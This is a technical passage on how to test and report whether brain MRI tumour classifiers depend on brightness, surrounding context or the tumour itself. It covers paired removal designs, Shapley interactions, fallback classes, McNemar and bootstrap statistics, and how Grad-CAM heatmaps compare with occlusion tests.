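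The accuracy lost in one of these tests can't be compared directly with the accuracy lost in another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, demonstrated the problem on photographs. Blurring an image suppresses its texture and distorting it on a grid suppresses its shape, but one operation may do more damage than the other. When they compared the two at similar levels of damage, networks appeared to rely more on texture, whereas unmatched comparisons had suggested that they relied more on shape. Similarly, a 30-point loss from reversed contrast and a 10-point loss from a dimmed tumour do not show that a classifier depends more on overall contrast than on the tumour's brightness.

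### How far published experiments go

Tests of this kind are rare for brain tumour classifiers. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) covers 213 studies published up to March 2026. None reported a measure of robustness, and only 18.8% tested their model on external data. The closest recent experiments measure something slightly different.

*VoxForge* (2026) describes an encoder for MRI, CT and PET scans and provides a good template for a remapping test. The MRI part of the test uses 240 small volumes, six from each of 40 scans. The changes applied to them include a histogram shift, gamma values of 0.7 and 1.5, reversed contrast and random noise. VoxForge's features changed less under these remappings than those of any other encoder in the comparison. This does not show that a diagnosis based on the features would be right, because an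 encoder could be perfectly stable by discarding brightness altogether, along with the contrast enhancement that helps to identify a tumour.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time in images from several fields. Models for ordinary photographs relied mostly on shape, while medical imaging models relied more on colour. Brain MRI scans have no colour, and brightness is only the nearest equivalent, so this result is a reason to suspect that brain MRI classifiers rely on brightness, but it is not evidence that they do.

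Duong and colleagues unintentionally ran a version of the other-sequence test. Their fine-tuned networks correctly classified about 94% of the tumour images from Figshare, which are all contrast-enhanced T1. The same networks correctly classified only 46 to 62% of 76 glioma images from SARTAJ, which include several sequences, and most of the misclassified images were labelled meningioma. A dependence on contrast-enhanced brightness could explain this drop, but so could the change of source, the different mix of viewing planes or the doubtful labels, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

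Tumours also vary naturally in brightness, so the experimenter can test its effect without editing the images. The experimenter measures each tumour's contrast with its surroundings and checks whether that contrast predicts the classifier's accuracy among tumours of the same type, size and source. The images are all real, so there is no distribution shift. But dim tumours may differ from bright ones in other ways, such as grade.

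### Baselines that use only brightness

Measuring how well brightness alone predicts the label is a useful first step before altering any images. Duong and colleagues gave a simple classifier six numbers per image: the mean, standard deviation and 99th percentile of brightness, the fraction of dark pixels, the mean brightness at the border, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the brightness levels. None of these numbers describes shape, and only the border value depends on position.

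| Images | Accuracy from six brightness statistics |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.1% |
| Standardised | 58.4% |

Nearly three-quarters of the images in this collection can be classified without any information about what they show. Guessing among the four classes would give about 25% accuracy, and no patient known from Figshare appeared in both the training and test sets.

The standardised images are the cropped and rescaled versions that Duong and colleagues also used for their thumbnail test. The 14.7-point drop suggests that much of the signal came from how each source had framed and scaled its images. Two of the six numbers, the fraction of dark pixels and the border brightness, depend on framing at least as much as on tissue. The remaining 58.4% is far above chance, but it doesn't have to come from tumours either, since the viewing plane and slice level also affect how much bright tissue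 is visible.

Standardising the images affected the deep networks much less. When Duong and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the standardised images, accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of that on the originals. The networks therefore don't need the framing and scale information that standardisation removed from the six statistics. Because these networks were retrained, the result doesn't show whether networks trained on the original images used that information.

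A brightness baseline that scores well shows that brightness could explain a given accuracy, but doesn't prove that the network relies on it. A low score doesn't rule out that reliance, because whole-image statistics miss local brightness. For example, the window rule above depends only on brightness, but a whole-image mean or percentile would fail to capture it if tumours were small. A fuller set of baselines would include the window rule and Cheng and colleagues' histogram of the brightness inside the tumour mask.

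The brightness values that distinguish tumour slices may lie below the bright end of the range. Kabiri and Tarman (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Brain MRI*, compared 20 slices with tumours and 20 without. The tumour slices had more pixels at a brightness of 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample is tiny, and there were no tumour masks to show whether those pixels were tumour. The healthy slices had a sharper peak near zero, so they may simply have contained more black background. Still, a percentile removal that deletes only the brightest few per cent of pixels would leave any cue in that range untouched.

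### Brightness against learned anomaly detectors

A brightness baseline can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, compared four learned anomaly detectors with plain brightness on 312 BraTS patients. The task was segmentation, or marking the abnormal voxels, so the results do not carry over directly to classifiers that name a tumour type.

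The four detectors were trained only on healthy T2 scans. Three, REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM, generate a healthy version of the scan and mark where the real scan differs from it. The fourth, AnomalyDINO, compares small patches with a store of healthy ones. The brightness baseline had no training and scored each voxel by its brightness, standardised with the mean and standard deviation across the patient's brain.

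The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the number of correctly marked voxels divided by the number of marked voxels plus the number of true tumour voxels. A perfect match scores 1. All four detectors beat T2 brightness when each method was allowed the same volume of false alarms, so they had clearly learned more than to mark bright T2 regions as abnormal. At an average of 20 cubic centimetres of false alarms per patient, the three reconstruction methods scored 0.44 to 0.46 higher than T2 brightness, and AnomalyDINO scored 0.098 higher.

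The researchers also calculated the AUC for voxels, the chance that a tumour voxel scores higher than a healthy one. Averaged over patients, FLAIR brightness had a higher AUC than all three reconstruction methods, beating the best of them, REFLECT, by 0.018. When the researchers pooled the voxels of all patients, REFLECT beat FLAIR brightness by 0.071. FLAIR brightness never beat the three methods in Dice, but it beat AnomalyDINO on every measure.

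The reversal probably occurs because brightness ranks voxels well within one patient but its scale differs between patients, so no single cut-off suits everyone. A threshold outperforms deep learning on the patient average but does worse on Dice, so reporting either measure alone would be misleading.

The comparison with FLAIR is not quite fair to the detectors, which never received FLAIR scans, as Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee point out. FLAIR also has an advantage because of how experts draw the masks. According to *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, the whole-tumour masks in BraTS 2021 include the abnormal tissue around the tumour that shows up on FLAIR, so comparing FLAIR brightness with these masks partly tests agreement with a definition based on FLAIR.

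In the same study, the researchers used the kind of natural-variation test described above to check whether a lesion's size and its contrast on T2 predicted whether each detector would find it. Size mattered most for every reconstruction method. Once they had allowed for size, higher contrast clearly helped REFLECT, helped AnomalyDINO slightly and had no consistent effect on the other two. Detectors trained on the same healthy scans can therefore differ in how much they depend on a lesion's brightness.

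### Why brighter images with correct answers prove little

Ahad, Song and Li (2026) examined brightness more directly in *BrainFusionNet*, but without an experiment. They trained a network that correctly classified about 98% of the images in two public tumour collections. Mean pixel brightness was 61 for the correctly classified images and 45 for the misclassified ones. They concluded that pixel intensity "directly influences correct and incorrect classifications".

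The study did not test whether changing an image's brightness changes the classifier's answer, so the difference shows only a correlation. Brightness varies with tumour type, source, sequence and the amount of black background, and any of these could also make an image easier to classify.

A made-up example shows how easily this happens. Suppose 1,000 images from one source have a mean brightness of 70 and the network classifies 99% of them correctly. Another 1,000 from a second source have a mean of 40, and it classifies 95% correctly. Brightness has no effect on accuracy within either source. The correctly classified images still average (990 × 70 + 950 × 40) / 1,940, or about 55, while the misclassified ones average (10 × 70 + 50 × 40) / 60, or 45.

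The paper's second analysis also conflicts with the first. It splits the images by type of answer:

| Group | Mean brightness | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| All correctly classified | 61 | 113 |
| All misclassified | 45 | 85 |
| True positives | 53 | 111 |
| True negatives | 48 | 98 |
| False positives | 50 | 114 |
| False negatives | 62 | 168 |

The false negatives were brighter on average than the true positives, the opposite of what one would expect if the conclusion were correct. Every false negative is also a misclassified image, yet the highest value is 168 among the false negatives and only 85 among all misclassified images, so Ahad and colleagues must have used different images or a different calculation for the two analyses.

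Testing their claim would take little extra work. Someone could brighten the misclassified images to a mean brightness of 61, darken the correctly classified ones to 45, and count how many classifications changed. Comparing each image with its altered copy keeps the tumour type, source and framing the same. The program must not rescale the brightness of the altered images before they reach the network.

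### When brightness is a legitimate sign

Dependence on brightness is not in itself a fault. Radiologists inject a contrast agent to make some tumours brighter, and a classifier that ignored brightness would miss one of the best signs in the scan. Dimming a tumour would probably make a radiologist less certain too, so a retained response of 1 is not necessarily ideal.

A radiologist, however, does more than apply a brightness threshold. Comparing the scans from before and after injection shows which tissue became brighter, so the radiologist does not count fat, which was already bright, as enhancement. A radiologist who knows the anatomy also expects a normal pituitary gland or a large vein to be bright. A classifier given a single contrast-enhanced slice has no earlier scan to compare, so it has to learn from the surroundings which bright tissue is normal.

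Dependence on brightness becomes a fault when it causes errors that a person reading the scan would not make. One sign is frequent false positives, especially on healthy structures that are normally bright. Another is poor accuracy on tumours that do not enhance after contrast. A classifier could miss these tumours and still score well on a dataset of mostly bright ones. Non-enhancing tumour tissue is common enough that *IDH status shapes glioma oncotopy*, a study of 644 gliomas, uses separate masks for the enhancing tumour on T1 and the non-enhancing lesion on FLAIR.

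Brightness is also a poor guide when it reflects the scanner or the software. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in brightness between public collections. Standard preprocessing made scans within a collection more alike, but a neural network's features still differed measurably between collections. A classifier may therefore learn to associate the brightness of one hospital's scans with the tumour type most common there, an association that will not hold at another hospital.

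The same classifier can therefore be acceptable for one purpose and unsafe for another. It may reasonably depend on brightness if it only sorts enhancing tumours that a radiologist has already found, on scans from one protocol. A classifier used for screening also needs to find dim tumours, so its testers should report accuracy separately for enhancing and non-enhancing tumours.

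## Combining removals and judging the size of an effect

Removing one region at a time can make every region look unimportant. Suppose a network can identify a pituitary tumour either from the tumour itself or from how low the slice is in the head. Accuracy barely falls if the experimenter covers only the tumour or blanks only the rest of the head, because one cue remains each time, even though the network needs at least one of them.

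*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls part of an image sufficient if masking everything else leaves the classification unchanged. Two regions that are each sufficient are redundant. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) warns that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a lot as a group.

Brain scans contain plenty of redundancy. In one experiment in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a network explained 77% of the variation in a statistically corrected measure of brain-stem volume. A new network, trained on scans with the brain stem and a 2-millimetre margin set to zero, still explained 31%. (Some of that could come from the hole, if its size followed each person's anatomy.)

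### The two-by-two design

The remedy is to remove the regions together as well as separately. With the tumour as one region and the context (everything outside the tumour mask) as the other, there are four versions of each slice:

| | Context removed | Context present |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour removed | v(0) | v(C) |
| Tumour present | v(T) | v(TC) |

Here v is the classifier's score on that version, such as its balanced accuracy. The interaction is

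I = v(TC) − v(T) − v(C) + v(0)

The second-order difference is zero if the tumour adds the same amount to the score with or without the context. It is negative if the two regions' contributions overlap, and positive if the network needs both, for example to compare the tumour's brightness with that of white matter. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies the same kind of difference to pairs of feature sets.

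The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here, one starts from the blank image, adds the regions in some order and records how much each raises the score. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Two regions have only two orders, so

φ(T) = ½ [v(T) − v(0)] + ½ [v(TC) − v(C)]

φ(C) = ½ [v(C) − v(0)] + ½ [v(TC) − v(T)]

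The two values always add up to v(TC) − v(0). The table shows the calculation for two invented cases with three tumour types, where guessing gives 0.33.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Tumour only | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Context only | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cost of removing the tumour | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cost of removing the context | 0.52 | 0.04 |
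| Shapley value of the tumour | 0.075 | 0.305 |
| Shapley value of the context | 0.535 | 0.305 |
| Interaction | −0.03 | −0.53 |

In Case A, which resembles the published results on Figshare, the single removals and the Shapley values both show that the context matters far more than the other region. In Case B, each removal lowers the score by only 0.04, so someone who ran only those two tests might conclude that the network uses neither region. The Shapley values correct this by giving each region half of the 0.61 gained over guessing.

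Shapley values can mislead too, because they split any interaction equally between the regions, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. For example, three networks could all score 0.33 on blank images and 0.94 on whole slices, but score 0.90, 0.635 and 0.33 respectively on either region alone. Both regions would have a Shapley value of 0.305 in all three networks, although the interactions would be −0.53, 0 and +0.61. Removing the tumour would lower the first network's score only to 0.90 but would reduce the third to guessing.

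*MinShap* (2026) adds that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it contributes nothing once all the other features are present. Publishing the four raw scores is therefore best, because readers can calculate everything else from them.

A negative interaction can also arise because scores cannot exceed 1. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.50 on a blank image, and each region independently multiplies the odds by 9. Either region alone gives 0.90, and both together give 0.988. The interaction is −0.31 in probability but zero in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Calculating the interaction on both scales shows whether the apparent redundancy is only a ceiling effect.

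For d regions, the Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other regions. Three regions, such as skull, tumour and the rest of the brain, require 8 versions of each slice, and four require 16. Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues, in *Here Comes the Explanation*, did the same with the four MRI sequences in BraTS instead of regions, which took one to two minutes per patient. Contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR had the highest values for outlining tumours.

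### How masked images distort the four scores

When a network is trained on whole slices, only one of the four versions matches its training data. The tumour-only slice differs from that data much more than the context-only slice does, so v(T) is probably too low. This affects both Shapley values.

Suppose the network in Case A would score 0.80 on tumours alone if it had been trained on images with blank surroundings. The tumour's Shapley value would then rise from 0.075 to 0.265, the context's would fall from 0.535 to 0.345, and the interaction would change from −0.03 to −0.41. The network, which had seemed not to use the tumour, would now seem to have two partly redundant sources of evidence. The drop in score from removing the tumour would still be 0.06, since that calculation does not use v(T).

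*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of distortion on photographs. As the researchers blacked out random patches, the predictions of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the image black, its predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so the researchers could leave out the removed patches instead of filling them, and its predictions changed much less.

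If a brain MRI classifier is a vision transformer, leaving out patches is worth trying, but square patches do not follow a tumour's outline, and the positions of the missing patches may still reveal where the tumour was. Jain and colleagues reduced the problem for the convolutional network by retraining it with half the patches removed at random. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lighter correction that adjusts a trained classifier for ablated inputs. In both cases, the results apply to the altered classifier rather than the original.

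*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes that filling in a feature realistically, based on the features that remain, can give credit to something the model never uses. For example, a program that generates a head around a pituitary tumour would probably produce a low slice. A network that used only slice level would then classify the image correctly, and the tumour would get credit even though the network had not used it.

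### Choosing the score

Removing a region can change the probability a network assigns to the true class without changing its accuracy. But this probability also depends on how confident the network is in general, so it is hard to compare between networks. Asare adjusted his networks' confidence by dividing their raw outputs by a constant called a temperature, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. This doesn't change which class a network predicts, but it can considerably change the apparent size of an effect.

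If removing the tumour lowers a two-class network's log-odds for the right answer from 4 to 2, the probability drops from 0.982 to 0.881, or by 0.10. With a temperature of 0.6, the same removal lowers it from 0.999 to 0.966, or by 0.03. Someone comparing networks should therefore calibrate them the same way first, and report accuracy alongside the change in probability or log-odds.

Results also need to be reported separately for each class. In an invented example, removing the tumour lowers balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.80. The loss could be similar for every tumour type, or accuracy could stay at 0.97 for pituitary tumours while falling from 0.96 to 0.94 for gliomas and from 0.88 to 0.49 for meningiomas. In the second case, the network depends on the tumour mainly for meningiomas.

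Photograph classes also differ in this way. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that the surroundings predict some classes, especially animals tied to one habitat, so well that the animal itself may often be redundant.

Classes also differ in accuracy before any removal, and a class that starts with many errors has less accuracy to lose. On the Kaggle collection, Asare's networks recognised only 82 to 84% of gliomas but at least 96% of every other class. On Figshare, with no patient in both the training and test sets, Li and Oluwadare found meningiomas the hardest to recognise, at 85 to 89%.

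### The class a network falls back on

A network's fallback class is the class it predicts for an empty image. Running the network on a few blank images, made with the fills used in the test, is enough to find it. This check matters because always predicting the same class gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 1/k with k classes, whichever class it is, so a score near chance does not show which class the network predicted.

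A model's accuracy can stay the same even when its answers change greatly. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports an experiment on bowel tissue images in which the model was also asked to classify a blank image, 1,800 times in each of two answer formats. In one format, it returned the same list of zeros every time. In the other, it nearly always ranked "background" first, with a score of 0.70, which is a sensible answer for an empty slide. Accuracy was 0.1111, or one in nine, in both formats.

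Blank images are not neutral inputs, and a network may be confident about them. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), black images reduced the share of "yes" answers to medical questions from 49% to 30%, with an average confidence of about 0.79. A model can also fall back on a default answer when only the lesion is removed. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested a medical model on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. The model still gave a diagnosis 88% of the time, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Both papers tested models that could have declined to answer, which an ordinary tumour classifier cannot do.

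The class the network falls back on may change with the fill. In an example from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the masked area was black. For brain scans, it is worth testing the network on blank images in black, mid-grey and the median brightness of the head, plus a few images of random noise.

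If the network falls back on "glioma" and nobody notices, it will seem to recognise gliomas whatever is removed. The tumour-only score of 0.42 in Case A could come from correct answers on 95% of gliomas, 20% of meningiomas and 11% of pituitary tumours. The 95% would not show that the network recognises gliomas from the tumour alone if it also called most of the other tumours gliomas. A table of true classes against the network's answers, for every version of the slice, would show whether it did.

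Sufficiency becomes meaningless for the fallback class, because even an empty region is sufficient for that answer. Shapley values calculated from the probability of the true class are also distorted. Suppose a blank image gets 0.85 for glioma and 0.05 for pituitary tumour, and whole slices of either type get 0.95 for the right answer. The regions' Shapley values would then sum to 0.10 for gliomas and 0.90 for pituitary tumours, a ninefold difference, even if the network used both types of tumour equally well.

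### Testing the same slices before and after

Each slice serves as its own comparison, so the appropriate test is a paired one. McNemar's test considers only the slices that the classifier gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Here is an invented example with 100 patients and one slice from each:

| | Correct with tumour covered | Wrong with tumour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on intact slice | 80 | 12 |
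| Wrong on intact slice | 3 | 5 |

Accuracy falls from 92% to 83%. If covering the tumour made no difference, each of the 15 changed slices would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b = 12 losses and c = 3 gains, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 · Σ C(15, k) / 2¹⁵, for k = 0 to 3

= 2 · (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768 = 0.035

The drop in accuracy alone is not enough to calculate p. With 17 losses and 8 gains, accuracy would also fall from 92% to 83%, but p would be 0.11.

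Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the exact test's false-alarm rate at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so the test is stricter than intended and misses more real effects than necessary. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example, this gives 0.035 − 455/32,768 = 0.021. The mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, although this is not guaranteed in general. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, also describes mid-p as often preferable for small and moderate samples.

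All these versions assume independent pairs, and slices from the same patient are not independent. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a study with several answers per person, uses an adjustment by Durkalski and colleagues that also suits slices:

χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ², where dₖ = (bₖ − cₖ) / nₖ

For patient k, bₖ is the number of losses, cₖ the number of gains and nₖ the number of slices. Suppose the 100 slices came from ten patients with ten slices each. One patient has eight of the losses, another has four, and a third has all three gains. The values of d are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3 for these patients and zero for the other seven, so χ² is 0.81 / 0.89, or 0.91. The p-value is about 0.34 instead of 0.035. The approximation is rough with so few patients, but an effect that comes almost entirely from two people is weak evidence.

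### Resampling patients

A p-value does not give the size of an effect, so an interval is needed as well. The usual method is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the test set. Li and Oluwadare resampled patients to compare ways of splitting the data, and the same procedure works for removals:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, separately within each tumour type, until there are as many as in the original test set.
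2. Keep every slice of each drawn patient, in all four versions. A patient drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate the four scores, the cost of each removal, the Shapley values and the interaction.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each result.

Using the same patients for all four versions keeps the comparison paired. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) does this in a design that also varies two components. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a large study of confidence intervals, found that the percentile method in step 4 was the most robust across settings. The "basic" bootstrap, which some software also offers, was almost always the least reliable.

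Resampling slices instead of patients makes the intervals too narrow. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains that resampling slices breaks the correlation between images of the same person. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) reports narrower slice-level intervals, including on BraTS.

By a standard approximation, m slices from one patient whose results have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent slices. With Figshare's average of 13 slices per patient and a correlation of 0.5, that is 13/7, or fewer than two. Asare resampled images rather than patients, so his intervals are probably too narrow.

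### Training the network more than once

Patient resampling treats the trained network as fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation that can come from retraining with a different random seed. Ren and colleagues compared how much two networks, Swin-UNETR and U-Net, depended on plain T1. In each of five folds, the 95% interval for the difference in Shapley value was only about 0.01 wide, but the difference ranged from about 0.02 in one fold to 0.16 in another. The folds also had different test patients, so training may not explain all of the variation.

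Networks with similar accuracy on whole slices can give different results after a removal. In Li and Oluwadare's replications, balanced accuracy on whole slices had a standard deviation of only 0.002 to 0.004 across training seeds. On the non-tumour part alone, the balanced accuracy of their 44 trained networks spanned a range of 0.13, although these networks differed in design and training data as well as seed.

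Retraining a model with more seeds does not add patients, however. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) makes this explicit for its test set, which stays at 26 patients however often the model is retrained. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) accounts for both kinds of variation by training each model with three seeds and, for some intervals, resampling the seeds as well as the images. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, so it makes sense to show each seed's result too.

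### Correcting for many comparisons

Six networks, three removals, three tumour types and four fills make 216 tests. Even if no removal had any effect, we would expect about 11 of these tests to give p-values below 0.05. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

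When Asare compared his six networks on whole images, 3 of the 15 p-values were below 0.05, but none remained significant after the correction. The smallest rose from 0.006 to 0.09, and the next from 0.016 to 0.23. The eight significant drops he found after removing the background would all remain significant after a correction for nine tests, though those tests also treat images as independent.

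The experimenter should choose and precisely define the main comparisons before looking at any results. Li and Oluwadare fixed five tests in advance but did not fully specify one of them, the trend across exposure levels. They had to decide later how to calculate it, which they acknowledge weakens that result.

A non-significant drop does not prove that a region is unimportant. To claim that a network does not depend on the skull, one can set a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and check that the whole interval for the drop lies within it.

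### What to report

*Explaining by Removing* reduces any removal method to three choices, which are how to remove a feature, which output to measure and how to summarise the effect. For a brain MRI classifier, a reader needs those and more:

- the source, sequence and viewing plane of the scans, by class
- the number of patients and slices in each set, how the split kept patients apart, and how the search for copies worked
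- whether the classifier was fixed, fine-tuned on images with holes, or retrained for each removal
- who or what drew each mask, any margin around it, and how many pixels it removed from each class
- the fill, and whether the removal came before or after brightness scaling and resizing
- the control region, its size and shape, and its result
- the scores for both regions, each alone and neither, if the test combines removals
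- accuracy and the change in the true-class score, separately for each class
- the answers to blank images, and a table of true classes against answers for every removal
- the numbers of losses and gains behind each paired test, and whether the test allowed for several slices per patient
- intervals from resampling patients, and separate results for each training seed
- every comparison the experimenter ran, which ones were planned, and the correction used

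## Comparing removal tests with heatmaps

Researchers in brain imaging use heatmaps far more often than removal tests. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel and colleagues counted the methods listed under brain imaging in a 2022 review and found 23 uses of Grad-CAM or a close relative, 5 of layer-wise relevance propagation and 2 of occlusion. A heatmap is quick to compute and covers the whole image at once, but it comes from the network's internal values and doesn't measure what happens to the output when part of the image changes.

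### How the two common heatmaps work

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature is present at each position in the image. Let A_k be grid k, N the number of positions in it, and s the network's score for the class of interest. Then

w_k = (1/N) Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all positions

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

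The weight w_k is the average rate at which the class score rises as the values in grid k rise. The program adds the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. A typical convolutional network reduces a 224-pixel slice to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 2% of the slice.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, each unit passes its share, called relevance, to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

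R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_h a_h w_hj] · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, and w_ij is the weight connecting it to unit j in the next layer. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back relevances of 4 and 2. The map has the same resolution as the image. Researchers usually modify the rule, for example by ignoring negative contributions, to get cleaner maps on photographs.

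### What a highlighted tumour leaves open

Both methods give one number per location. A high number over a tumour could come from the tumour's brightness, texture, border or shape, and the map does not separate them.

The brightness rule described earlier outputs "tumour" when any 30-by-30-pixel window is bright enough. Its score is the mean of the 900 pixels in the brightest window, so the gradient is 1/900 at each of those pixels and zero everywhere else. In the made-up slice, that window lies inside the tumour. A gradient heatmap would therefore fall entirely on the tumour, even though the rule measures only brightness.

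Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, inferred more from such maps. They compared six architectures on images merged from four public datasets, and ShuffleNetV2 was the most accurate in cross-validation, at 98.4%. In their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted the mass near the skull for meningiomas, irregular tissue within the brain for gliomas, and the area around the pituitary gland for pituitary tumours. They concluded that the network relies on relevant tumour regions rather than skull or background artefacts, and that its accuracy reflects "meaningful anatomical learning".

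There is a reasonable case for this. We would not expect such maps from a network that relied on a printed label in the corner, and the highlighted places differ between tumour types as anatomy predicts. Gupta and Gupta also report the result that fits their interpretation least well. When they retrained ShuffleNetV2 without one of the datasets and tested it on that dataset, accuracy was only 66.2%. They accept that relying on the right regions does not guarantee robustness. (The excluded dataset had supplied 35,500 of about 49,000 images, so the network also had much less to learn from.)

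The paper infers from the meningioma maps that the network learned shape and boundaries rather than overall texture. This inference is weak because the maps show only where the network responded, and a network that responded to any compact bright mass could produce the same maps. The maps are also selected examples, although part of the data came from Figshare, whose original files include expert masks, so the maps could have been measured against those masks across many images.

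In *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification* (2023), Rustom, Parva and colleagues trained networks to detect camouflaged animals, then retrained them on T1 and T2 scans of gliomas, meningiomas and healthy brains. The networks' sensitivity maps highlighted the tumour, compressed tissue and shifts of the brain's midline. The researchers suggest that the networks' approach is fairly similar to that of trained radiologists.

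The evidence in *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification* suits its claim better than a highlighted tumour alone would, because radiologists use compression and midline shift, and a simple brightness threshold would not respond to either as such. Pretraining on camouflaged animals also makes sense, since they are hard to find by brightness or colour. Pretraining improved accuracy, most of all on T2 scans, although according to the later journal version, the best model was still about 6% less accurate than the best earlier work.

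On T2 images, the fluid in a ventricle is bright, so a heatmap that highlights the ventricle does not show whether the network responds to its brightness or its displacement. Comparing patients with and without a midline shift, or changing the fluid's brightness but not its outline, would help to separate the two.

### Heatmaps against expert masks

Asare compared heatmaps with expert masks on 165 test images. The tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average. He recorded how often the map's highest point fell inside the tumour and what share of the map's total value (its energy) fell there. A map unrelated to the tumour would score about 1.6% on both.

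The heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of cases, a result achieved by Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny. Many other combinations of network and method scored below 10%. The share of heatmap energy inside the tumour ranged from 0.25 to 6.2 times the chance level and depended heavily on the heatmap method. On ViT-L/16, for example, Grad-CAM++ put 10.0% of its energy in the tumour, while EigenCAM put 2.0% there.

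The coarse grid partly explains this. The average tumour is smaller than one cell of a 7 × 7 grid, so even a well-placed highlight spills over the tumour's edge. However, MedSigLIP-448 has a 32 × 32 grid, and the energy of its Grad-CAM maps in the tumour is only 1.2 times the chance level.

A map that misses the tumour may also be correct. Nearly all of these images had a near-copy in the training folder or came from a patient known to have other images there, and every network classified at least 98% of the Figshare test images correctly. A network that recognised the patient could classify the image without using the tumour, and an accurate map would then highlight something else.

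Asare also ran an occlusion test on 40 images. He divided each into a 14 × 14 grid, blanked one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the true class fell. These drops form a second map that can be compared with Grad-CAM's. The tumour filled about 2.1% of the area of these images. The last column gives accuracy on the full test set with only the background visible.

| Network | Grad-CAM energy near the image border | Grad-CAM energy in the tumour | Occlusion energy in the tumour | Accuracy on background alone |
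|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.5% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 3.9% | 9.6% | 3.8% | 27.7% |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.8% | 6.4% | 2.7% | 39.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.9% | 6.1% | 5.3% | 27.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 41.5% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 35.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 25.9% |

Of the six networks, DINOv2-L has the least Grad-CAM energy in the tumour and the most occlusion energy there, so for dependence on the tumour it ranks last by Grad-CAM and first by occlusion. The occlusion ranking is also uncertain, because it is based on 40 images and has no control for the effect of blanking a square.

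Three transformers, ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448, put 33 to 42% of their Grad-CAM energy in what Asare calls the outer 10% border of the image. If this border is a tenth of the image's area, that is three to four times what an even spread would give. If it is a strip one-tenth of the image's width along each side, it covers 36% of the image (1 − 0.8²), and the figures are close to an even spread.

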